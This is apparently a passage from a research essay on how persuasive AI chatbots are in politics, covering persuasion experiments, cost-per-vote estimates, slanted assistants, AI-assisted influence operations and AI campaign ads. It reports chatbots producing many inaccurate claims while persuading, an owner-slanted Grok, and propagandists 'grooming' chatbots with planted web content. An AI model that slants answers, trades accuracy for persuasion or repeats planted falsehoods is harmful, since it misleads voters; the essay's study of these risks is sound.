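Most people haven't thought hard about in-state tuition, but many have firm opinions about who should be president. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to a chatbot that backed one of the two leading candidates. The reported effect is the difference between participants who talked to one candidate's chatbot and those who talked to the other's, with no neutral group for comparison. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved its participants by half that difference.

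The gap was 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland, on a scale from complete preference for one candidate to complete preference for the other. In Canada, people who had talked to the bot for Mark Carney were also 8.4 points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who had talked to the bot for Pierre Poilievre. In the United States, the same difference for Kamala Harris was 3.1 points.

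The most likely reason for the small American effect is that Americans had already made up their minds, especially about Donald Trump, who was running for the third time. Consistent with this, a statistical model based mainly on people's starting preferences accounts for 94% of the variation in their final preferences in the United States, compared with about 79% in the other two countries. The study's design also played some part, because half of the American conversations were about the candidates' personalities, which persuaded people less than policy did. The regression results imply a gap of roughly 3.8 points when the bots discussed policy and 1.9 when they discussed personality. Even the 3.8-point gap is far below those in Canada and Poland.

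The same team also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise certain psychedelic drugs, on which few voters had fixed views. Among the 193 participants who held no extreme opinion about it, those who talked to a bot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to a bot arguing against it. The sample is small, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it fits the pattern that conversation with AI persuades most where people know least. This makes it easier to sway voters on an obscure referendum question or an unfamiliar candidate than to make citizens love an unpopular ruler they have watched for ten years.

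According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in these election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A chatbot campaign that hid this aim might be more persuasive. The difference may be slight, though, because earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

### Many facts, some of them false

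Several of these experiments suggest that chatbots persuade by supplying a lot of information. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. In the contest with the debaters, slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Listeners then rated it much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, and somewhat lower on how well it understood them. When Lin and colleagues told some of their chatbots not to use facts or evidence, the gap between the rival bots fell from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland.

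Chen and colleagues question how much facts matter. They gave models the 2025 study's instruction to argue with facts, word for word, and found no overall benefit. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. The researchers also rated thousands of conversations for ten techniques. Citing named sources and numbers had no link with changes of opinion, while urging people to do something, such as calling their representative, had the strongest link. They note that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general, which would exaggerate the importance of facts in the Canadian and Polish results.

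The same objection applies to slowing the AI down, because this makes replies shorter and later as well as reducing the number of claims. On the other side, the ratings by Chen and colleagues only show which techniques appeared in successful conversations. A chatbot may call for action because the listener is already starting to agree. The evidence that volume matters is still fairly strong, because it comes from different teams using different methods. But asking a model for more facts is evidently not a reliable way to make it more persuasive.

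Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check more than 466,000 of the models' claims, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. However, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, about twice the average.

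The researchers tested whether false claims made the AI more persuasive and found that they did not. When told to make up information, one model became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly.

In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them. Listeners' suspicions of lying were almost unrelated to whether the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Lying therefore gives a propagandist with a chatbot no particular advantage, but no disadvantage either, at least within a single conversation.

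If manipulation means trickery, a conversation in which three claims in ten are false is at least partly manipulation, even if nobody intended it. Checking each claim isn't enough to rule out manipulation. David Rand, a senior author on both the *Science* and *Nature* studies, told AIhub in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". A chatbot told to argue one side omits things by design, and unlike in a courtroom, nobody in the conversation is assigned to argue the other side.

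Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the two studies, that bots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than bots supporting left-leaning ones. This held across countries and models, even though the bots were instructed to stay factual. The commentary suggests that the bots were exploiting imbalances in the models' knowledge.

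### Does it help to know the listener?

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, popularized a very different account of persuasion. In March 2018 newspapers reported that the firm had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never dealt with it. A personality quiz app had collected data on the people who took the quiz and on their Facebook friends. The firm, which worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, had boasted that it could infer voters' personalities and show each of them the advertisement most likely to work. Many people came to believe that anyone with enough personal data could steer voters without their noticing.

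The firm's record doesn't support the boast very well. The UK Information Commissioner investigated the firm and reported in 2020 that its methods were mainly standard ones. The Commissioner also thought its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the data used to build them. But a weak firm's results in 2016 are poor evidence of what a modern language model could do with the same files, and several experiments have now tested that.

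In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and none of the three methods tested added more than one point. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that came with these details plus nine further facts, including age, gender and party. They also gave all of this information to the system that picked the best reply. In Poland, Lin and colleagues removed personalisation from some bots, and the gap between the rival bots shrank by 1.6 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

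In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring messages or holding a conversation. They divided nearly 3,700 Americans among control groups and four versions of GPT-4, each of which argued against the participant's view on immigration or schools. One version wrote a single generic message, and another wrote one tailored to the person's background and beliefs. A third held a six-turn debate, and the last conducted a motivational interview, a therapy technique that uses questions to help people talk themselves into a change. All four moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points. The researchers had predicted that the interview would work best, but it was often the least effective, according to Petrova's *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (2026).

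The two sets of results on tailoring conflict less than they seem to, because Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of two points or more and would have missed a gain of 0.43. The results on conversation conflict more seriously. In the 2025 UK study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and the difference with GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points.

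The studies' designs may explain their different results. To isolate the effect of interaction, Argyle and colleagues kept the arguments similar in all four versions, and they confirmed afterwards that the arguments were similar. The UK chatbots could bring up new facts at every turn. If conversation persuades mainly because it leaves room for more claims, it should lose its advantage when the claims are held constant, and both teams could be right. Another difference is that the Americans talked to an older model. An experiment that varied the number of claims and the amount of interaction separately would settle the question better than either study did.

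Argyle and colleagues cite other teams who reported significant benefits from messages customised by a language model. The tests so far also have limits that favour sceptics of tailoring. A "non-personalised" chatbot still answers the listener's objections, which is a kind of tailoring that no database can improve on much. The personal information was mostly demographic and political, and each participant talked to the bot only briefly. The experiments don't cover the different sort of information a companion app would have after a year of nightly conversations about someone's divorce and debts.

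Still, there is little experimental support for the fear, inspired by Cambridge Analytica, of hidden messages tailored to each person's personality. The chatbots that changed people's views most used many arguments that would have worked on nearly anyone. Personal data may be more useful for deciding whom to approach than what to say. For someone who wants to control a population, a file on every citizen looks more useful for making threats than for persuasion.

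### From opinions to actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can get people to do more than move a slider on a survey. The researchers asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed.

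A conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. All eight strategies tested in the second experiment worked, with effects ranging from 16.2 to 23.7 points. The most effective let the model choose from and combine the others during the conversation. The least effective was arguing with facts about the issue, although that was among the best at changing opinions.

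Chatbots that changed opinions more did not reliably collect more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, and neither differs reliably from zero. With so few chatbots to compare, and signature effects so close together, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate link. Still, most rankings of chatbots rest on surveys alone, and these results give a reason to distrust them.

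A further analysis may explain the mismatch. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already had. The chatbots therefore gained signatures mainly by prompting people to act on views they already held. Parties put a lot of effort into this kind of mobilisation, which can win elections but doesn't turn opponents into supporters. It could also help the opponents of a repressive government, since each quiet sympathiser whom a chatbot persuaded to sign might bring out others, as in Granovetter's threshold model. But signing would be far more dangerous under such a government than in these experiments, where people risked only getting more email.

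The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. In their last experiment against human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the option of donating some of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and people who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more, a difference of 14.7p. Here the model did use information, specifically concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is a small sacrifice, so the result doesn't show that AI could as easily get people to give up a month's wages or a vote.

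### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the 2025 study after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In the US election experiment, roughly a third of the effect remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai.

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with the debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also offered participants in the donation experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first. Neither those who had talked to AI nor those who had talked to canvassers gave detectably more than the control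 group.

The effect that remained after ten months suggests that some participants had really been persuaded, since people who had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to keep it up. But 1.9 points is a small lasting effect for one of the most persuasive systems anyone has tested, and during those months the participants were living in a country where other people could argue against its claims.

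All of these figures describe one conversation, or a few at most, but many people now talk to a chatbot every day. None of the experiments ran long enough to show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which matters a great deal to anyone hoping to govern by persuasion. If they do, a chatbot that kept returning to the same theme could eventually move people much further than any experiment has. If each conversation only restores what had faded since the last one, daily use would keep opinion only a few points from where it started.

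## Would that persuasion change votes outside an experiment?

An argument can't change the mind of someone who never hears it. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person has to receive a message, which means coming across it and paying enough attention to take it in, and then has to accept it. Roughly:

share of people persuaded = share who receive the message × share of those who accept it

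If one person in a hundred receives a message and one in ten of those accepts it, the message persuades one person in a thousand. Doubling its audience would have the same effect as making it twice as convincing.

Zaller argues that people who follow politics closely receive the most political messages but are often the least likely to accept them, because they know enough to reject claims that conflict with their views. People who ignore politics have fewer counterarguments ready, but political messages seldom reach them. Chatbots seem to persuade most on subjects that people know little about, so the people they could persuade most easily may also be the hardest to reach.

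Paid experiments don't test whether a persuader can get people to engage, because everyone in them has already agreed to take part. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues typically spent 14 minutes talking to the persuader, and the researchers acknowledge that such conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

How many people see a message may also matter more than how persuasive it is. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay from December 2025, argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average. AI was only about one and a half times as persuasive as elite debaters, a small advantage by comparison.

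### What a vote costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of both steps together. It began with an experiment in which some Americans watched a three-minute video and others talked to a chatbot. Each method raised support for lower in-state college tuition for immigrants who are in the US illegally by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained a month later. The researchers used 5 points as the starting effect for both methods.

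Campaign practitioners told the researchers that 1,000 views of an unskippable YouTube ad had recently cost about $50, or 5 cents a view. People at home pay less attention than paid participants, so the researchers assumed the ad would have only 1% of the experimental effect, or 0.05 percentage points. At that rate, gaining one supporter takes 2,000 views and costs $100.

To find out what it costs to get a stranger to talk to a chatbot, the researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat, and 55 people typed at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents of computing. The researchers kept the whole 5-point effect this time, so gaining one supporter took 20 conversations and cost $74. Offering people a dollar to talk lowered this to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a paid survey site, lowered it to $48.

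Chatbots therefore look cheaper only because the researchers counted 100% of the chatbots' effect but 1% of the advertisements' effect. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would survive in the real world, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers chose the lowest answer because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

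The table shows how much the estimate depends on that choice. Only the top row is from Chen and colleagues. The other rows are new calculations using their method with different assumptions.

| Share of the experimental effect kept | Cost per vote, advertisements | Cost per vote, chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $100 | $74 |
| 14% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $7 | $74 |
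| 14% for both | $7 | $526 |
| 1% for both | $100 | $7,360 |

A conversation costs more than 70 times as much as a view of an advertisement, so if both methods lose the same share of their effect, advertisements are far cheaper for the same effect. Chatbots probably lose a smaller share, because someone who has clicked on an invitation and typed a reply is paying attention, while someone waiting for a YouTube video to start may not be. But even if chatbots keep their full effect, they are cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 1.4% of theirs, and most of the experts expected advertisements to keep much more.

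Newer models narrow the gap but don't close it. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a conversation was at most a little over twice as effective as a campaign video, which is too small an advantage to make up for a 70-fold higher cost of reaching someone.

In addition, the 2025 experiment measured agreement with a policy, not votes. Americans' preferences between presidential candidates moved much less in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, so winning a vote for a candidate would probably cost more by either method.

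It is also hard to get people to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 had a conversation in which they typed at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that, at that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. They think this estimate may be too high, because people tend to respond better to a university than to other advertisers. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 votes.

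Fewer than 57,000 votes can decide a presidential election if they are in the right states. In 2020, Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by about 43,000 votes combined, and without those states he would not have had an Electoral College majority. Showing the same advertisement to all of the roughly 18 million adults in those states would have yielded about 8,000 votes at the researchers' rate. That would not have changed the 2020 result, but it could decide a closer election.

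These figures come from single conversations about a few issues with one of two models that are now old. Chen and colleagues note that chatbots may become more persuasive as users come to trust them, and that other uses of AI, such as flooding social media, might cost less. Text messages could also reach people who would never click on an invitation to debate a chatbot, although most of them can still ignore a text. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that campaigns already send billions of texts each election cycle and that some reportedly use AI to hold conversations with the voters who answer.

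### How voters react to AI outreach

People may object to a campaign that uses a chatbot to talk to them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom to name a political or social issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk to them about it. The campaign would use either a human or an AI chatbot, and would aim either to inform or to persuade.

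The chatbot did worse on five of the six outcomes in both countries. People rated AI outreach 0.58 points less acceptable than human outreach in the United States and 0.55 points less acceptable in the United Kingdom, on a seven-point scale. They also thought less of the organisation behind it and said they would be more likely to avoid campaigns in future. The sixth outcome, willingness to take part, was almost the same for the human and the chatbot.

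If those answers are a good guide, a campaign that uses AI loses goodwill, but people remain as willing to talk to it, at least at first. The damage would come later, if people stopped answering campaigns altogether. Some people may even prefer a chatbot. British participants who usually avoid political conversations responded more favourably to the chatbot, relative to the human, than other participants did.

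Participants in this experiment only had to say whether they would talk to a chatbot, though, which is easier than doing it. The tiny response to the Meta advertisement is better evidence of what people do when they can scroll past. The participants also knew the campaign was using AI. A campaign that hides its use of AI avoids the penalty until someone finds out, so laws requiring disclosure would make the penalty matter more. But disclosure might not make the arguments less convincing. In the 2025 experiment on college tuition, a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

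### Assistants that people already consult

If the owner of a popular chatbot slanted its answers toward one party, the slanted answers would reach people who already come to it with questions. The owner would not have to look for an audience, as a campaign does, or advertise.

So far, few people ask chatbots about elections. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,273 adults in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% were using chatbots for information about those elections. In a May poll reported by the newsletter caucusai in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of registered voters said they planned to get political information from chatbots. The two polls covered different groups and asked different questions, but people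 often don't follow through on plans like these.

The British figure is somewhat higher. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. It found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots for political information.

Most of the 8% of Americans who Pew found use AI chatbots for election information wanted facts. According to a local news report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of them looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked something they had heard or read. 40% of them, or about 3% of all U.S. adults, wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. But a slanted chatbot could also influence people who don't ask for advice, because someone who asks where two candidates stand on taxes relies on it to describe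 both positions fairly.

Other uses of AI reach more people. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day (Pew Research Center, 2026), and 15% get news from them at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Search engines have the widest reach, with 77% of adults seeing AI summaries in their results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). People see these summaries without choosing to consult an AI, but a few sentences above the search results leave much less room for argument than a long conversation.

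Chatbots and AI search summaries currently give mostly accurate answers about voting. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, who tested them on when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Some models refused to answer. Accuracy was mostly about 92 to 95%, and it was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. An error rate of 5 to 8% is still high for information such as a registration deadline, because a voter who believes the wrong date may lose the chance to vote.

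Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Even so, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found that people in the UK learned as much about politics from chatbots as from searching the web. They concluded that the move to chatbots may not increase belief in political misinformation. That is reassuring about chatbots as companies now run them, but it doesn't rule out that an owner could deliberately use one to mislead people.

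### What happens when the assistant is slanted

A few experiments have tested deliberately biased assistants. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Democrats and Republicans discuss political questions with a chatbot that leaned left, leaned right or was neutral. One task covered obscure policies, and in another participants played a mayor dividing money among public services. Participants tended to move toward the chatbot's bias even when it went against their own party. Those who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less.

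An AI assistant can also influence people while helping them write. In *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested text favouring one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned toward that side.

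Neither experiment involved a real vote, and both used topics on which many people have no firm opinion. They suggest that a slanted assistant can influence people who want help rather than an argument, but they can't show how much it would sway someone who has already picked a candidate.

A chatbot's owner needs few accomplices to slant its answers. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about baseball, so users noticed almost immediately. xAI said someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation. A slant that appeared only in answers about politics, and worked by leaving out information, would be much harder to spot.

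A rough calculation can indicate how much slanted chatbots could shift votes at present. Suppose one company ran every chatbot that Americans consulted about the 2026 elections and slanted them all toward the same side. Suppose also that a conversation shifts voting intentions by half the gap that Lin and colleagues found between rival bots, or about 1.6 points on their American figure and 4.2 on their Canadian one. If 8% of adults consulted the chatbots, the favored candidate's share would rise by about 0.1 or 0.3 points. If half of adults did, it would rise by about 0.8 or 2.1 points, which could decide a close national race.

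The calculation assumes that a quick factual question sways people as much as a whole persuasive conversation, that the effect doesn't fade, and that one company has a monopoly, which none does. On the other hand, it counts only one conversation, and someone who uses the same assistant every day could meet the same slant hundreds of times before an election.

### Rival campaigns and a single owner

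If two campaigns have equally good chatbots and reach the same voters, much of their persuasion should cancel out. This is consistent with Zaller's work, which suggests that people who hear both sides tend to accept the one that fits what they already believe. Cheap AI could even help the weaker side. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that small charities and grassroots activists might use it to compete with richer rivals.

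Opposing campaigns are unlikely to cancel each other out completely. A campaign with more money can reach more people, and in a local election or an obscure referendum one side may barely have a campaign. But as was true before chatbots, the advantage comes mainly from reaching people the other side doesn't, and an opponent who notices can respond.

Even if both campaigns have equal access to AI, the company that supplies it could favor one of them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever builds and controls the models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions the models can be used to argue for. Both campaigns might pay the same price for the same chatbot and find that it produces good arguments for only one of them. The company could also slant the assistant that the public uses, and the opposing campaign may not know there is anything to rebut.

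Competition between companies limits this power because voters can ask another chatbot the same question, and journalists and rival companies have good reasons to compare the answers. Participants in the persuasion experiments rarely spotted false claims, so other people need to test the assistants regularly, as Greene did for voting information, and check for missing arguments as well as factual errors.

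A government that controls which AI assistants its citizens may use could remove competing political messages. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce at scale even with widespread AI, partly because most people will continue to consume little political news. It describes states that control AI development as a greater danger, because they could build their preferred account of events into the technology. Their citizens would have no other chatbot to check the answers against, and the opposition might not be allowed to reply. Citizens could still use the official assistant for recipes and homework and avoid asking it about politics.

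## What have AI-assisted influence campaigns done in real elections?

An influence operation is an organised campaign to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. A foreign government usually cannot control which chatbots or news sites another country's citizens use, so it has to send its messages in from outside, often under a false name. Political parties and companies also run influence operations, sometimes in their own countries. Much of what the public knows about AI's role in these operations comes from the companies whose tools the operators used, which have some interest in reporting that they caught the problem early and that it did little damage.

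### Output, reach and effect

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in 2024 that influence operators had used its models to write comments and articles in several languages, invent names and biographies for social media accounts, do research, fix simple code, and translate and proofread texts. Operators now also make deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video of events that did not happen. Some use chatbots to write reports for their bosses.

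Most of this increases how much an operation publishes. But a thousand fluent comments in Spanish have no reach if only other fake accounts "like" them, and no effect if real people read them and scroll on.

Most operations in 2024 did not reach many people. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that AI had helped operators produce more material with fewer errors, but that the operations OpenAI found had not attracted large audiences. Few real people replied, and some of those who did called the posts fake. Ben Nimmo, who investigates these campaigns for OpenAI, said the operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it". That October, Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024) described the impact on that year's US election as apparently modest.

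### Planted articles and a school event in Peru

Two years later, some operators were reaching people more effectively by using the existing audiences of real institutions. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes two such operations, one Russian and one Iranian.

The Russian operators worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of their activity seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center and hired local people who apparently did not know who they were working for. Much of what the center published seems to have been those employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but NPR's *OpenAI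 caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that they mostly used it to tell their superiors how well their work was going.

In one memo they said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching influence operation it has found because a politician responded in public, which suggests that the others achieved little.

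The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. People who run propaganda campaigns need to impress whoever pays them, so their claims of success deserve little trust.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish articles for small outlets around the world. They published almost 100 articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran and less often about American politics. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled far more a few years ago to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. So AI did help the operators, but their readers came from the outlets. OpenAI found that campaigns to place stories in established media seemed to reach more people than networks of fake social media accounts.

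A well-written, elaborately prepared campaign can still fail to find an audience. Another Russian operation that OpenAI shut down built a website of copied and misattributed academic work, with an index of "sovereignty" that flattered Russia, but it appears to have reached relatively few people. A set of accounts from China posted material against American data centres and tariffs, and OpenAI does not suggest that they shifted public opinion. Few of these operations mainly targeted elections.

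### A false accusation that chatbots repeated

On 20 October 2026, the second day of early voting in Texas, an account on X posted a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably made with AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account. Graphika, a social network analysis company, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had made a similar false accusation against Minnesota governor Tim Walz in 2024.

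Texas has more than 18 million registered voters. Even if each of those views had come from a different Texas voter, which is very unlikely, fewer than one in twenty would have seen the video that day.

The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the false claim, according to NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter. Someone who doubts a shocking video may well ask a chatbot about it, so the error could mislead people trying to check.

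The chatbots probably failed because of a "data void". When a claim is a few hours old, journalists haven't yet investigated it, and a search finds little except the claim itself. Search engines have had this problem for years. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends that chatbots tell users when little information is available, as many search engines do. It also argues that chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could, but this goes beyond the evidence because its article gives no figure for how many people received the false answer.

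It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 meant to fool the chatbots. Some researchers worry about "LLM grooming", in which propagandists flood the web with articles so that language models will absorb them. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, about a third of the time. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots in a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* and found disinformation in only 5% of answers. NewsGuard had asked specifically about falsehoods the network was spreading, which helps explain its higher figure. Alyukov and colleagues thought data voids explained their results better than deliberate grooming.

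If so, planted falsehoods should work best on new or obscure subjects and lose their effect once reliable reporting appears. A falsehood that lasts only a day or two can still matter during early voting, because people usually can't change a ballot they have already cast.

### A Chinese contractor's files

In August 2025, Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University described 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company linked to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents describe a system that collects social media data, profiles individuals, and uses AI to write posts for realistic fake accounts and adjust them as people respond. They also describe work related to Hong Kong's 2020 national security law and Taiwan's 2024 election. GoLaxy had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public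 figures, but Benson and Goldstein found no sign that it had run a campaign in the United States. The company denied their account.

Files like these are good evidence of what a company was trying to build or sell, but not of what it achieved. Taiwan's voters elected Lai Ching-te, the candidate Beijing least wanted, but his party lost its majority in the legislature. We can't tell from either result what effect GoLaxy's work had, because we don't know how people would have voted without it.

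The profiles may matter more than the posts, because files on 117 legislators would be a useful starting point for putting pressure on them.

### The election Romania annulled

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had mostly polled in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and then confirmed the result. On 4 December, the president declassified intelligence documents about the campaign. They described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and a single user who had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. He had declared no campaign spending. Two days later, shortly before the run-off, the court annulled the whole election, citing undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technologies and AI.

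AI's role in this is hard to determine. The documents mainly describe coordinated accounts and paid influencers, which campaigns had used for years before chatbots existed.

The dispute over who was behind the campaign began almost immediately. Intelligence officials compared it with Russian operations elsewhere. In late December, however, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced part of the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which was then in government. The party had paid for videos that described the qualities of a good president without naming a candidate, and Georgescu's supporters filled the comments. The party denied intending to help him.

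In September 2025, prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order, which he denies, and said a Russian online campaign had helped him. In February 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published material in which TikTok told the European Commission it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to his campaign. Somebody paid for promotion that Georgescu never declared, but the public evidence doesn't settle who organised the whole effort or how many of his 2.1 million votes it produced.

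Romania voted again in May 2025, with Georgescu barred from standing. George Simion, another far-right candidate, had won 14% in the annulled round. He took 41% in the new first round but lost the run-off. The far right's support evidently didn't depend on the 2024 TikTok campaign, though the campaign may have helped Georgescu win that support instead of Simion.

The reaction to an influence campaign can also do damage. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, concluded that courts should cancel elections only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely solely on classified intelligence to do so. Without such limits, a ruler who lost an election could cancel it by alleging foreign manipulation, with no need to deceive voters.

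### AI in the US midterms

Before the US midterms of 3 November 2026, researchers tracking AI-made material focused mostly on ordinary campaign ads. Unlike covert influence operations, these ads usually name a sponsor, even if they don't mention the use of AI.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, identified at least $19.7 million of spending on AI-made or AI-enhanced ads by late May (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). The total reached just under $80 million for 164 ads by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026) and $137 million by 11 October (*GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*, 2026). The group had detected less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

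These totals are certainly too low, because the Wesleyan Media Project finds AI ads through disclaimers, news reports and its own staff's viewing, and misses any that look ordinary. They also combine very different uses of AI, from generating a handshake instead of buying stock footage to fabricating a speech by an opponent. $137 million is still a small part of the advertising. Advertisers spent $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks to 11 October.

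Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the AI ads and 88% of the spending. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, told Rogelberg that he attributes this to the party's more favourable view of the technology. Democrats accounted for 11% of the ads in the September count.

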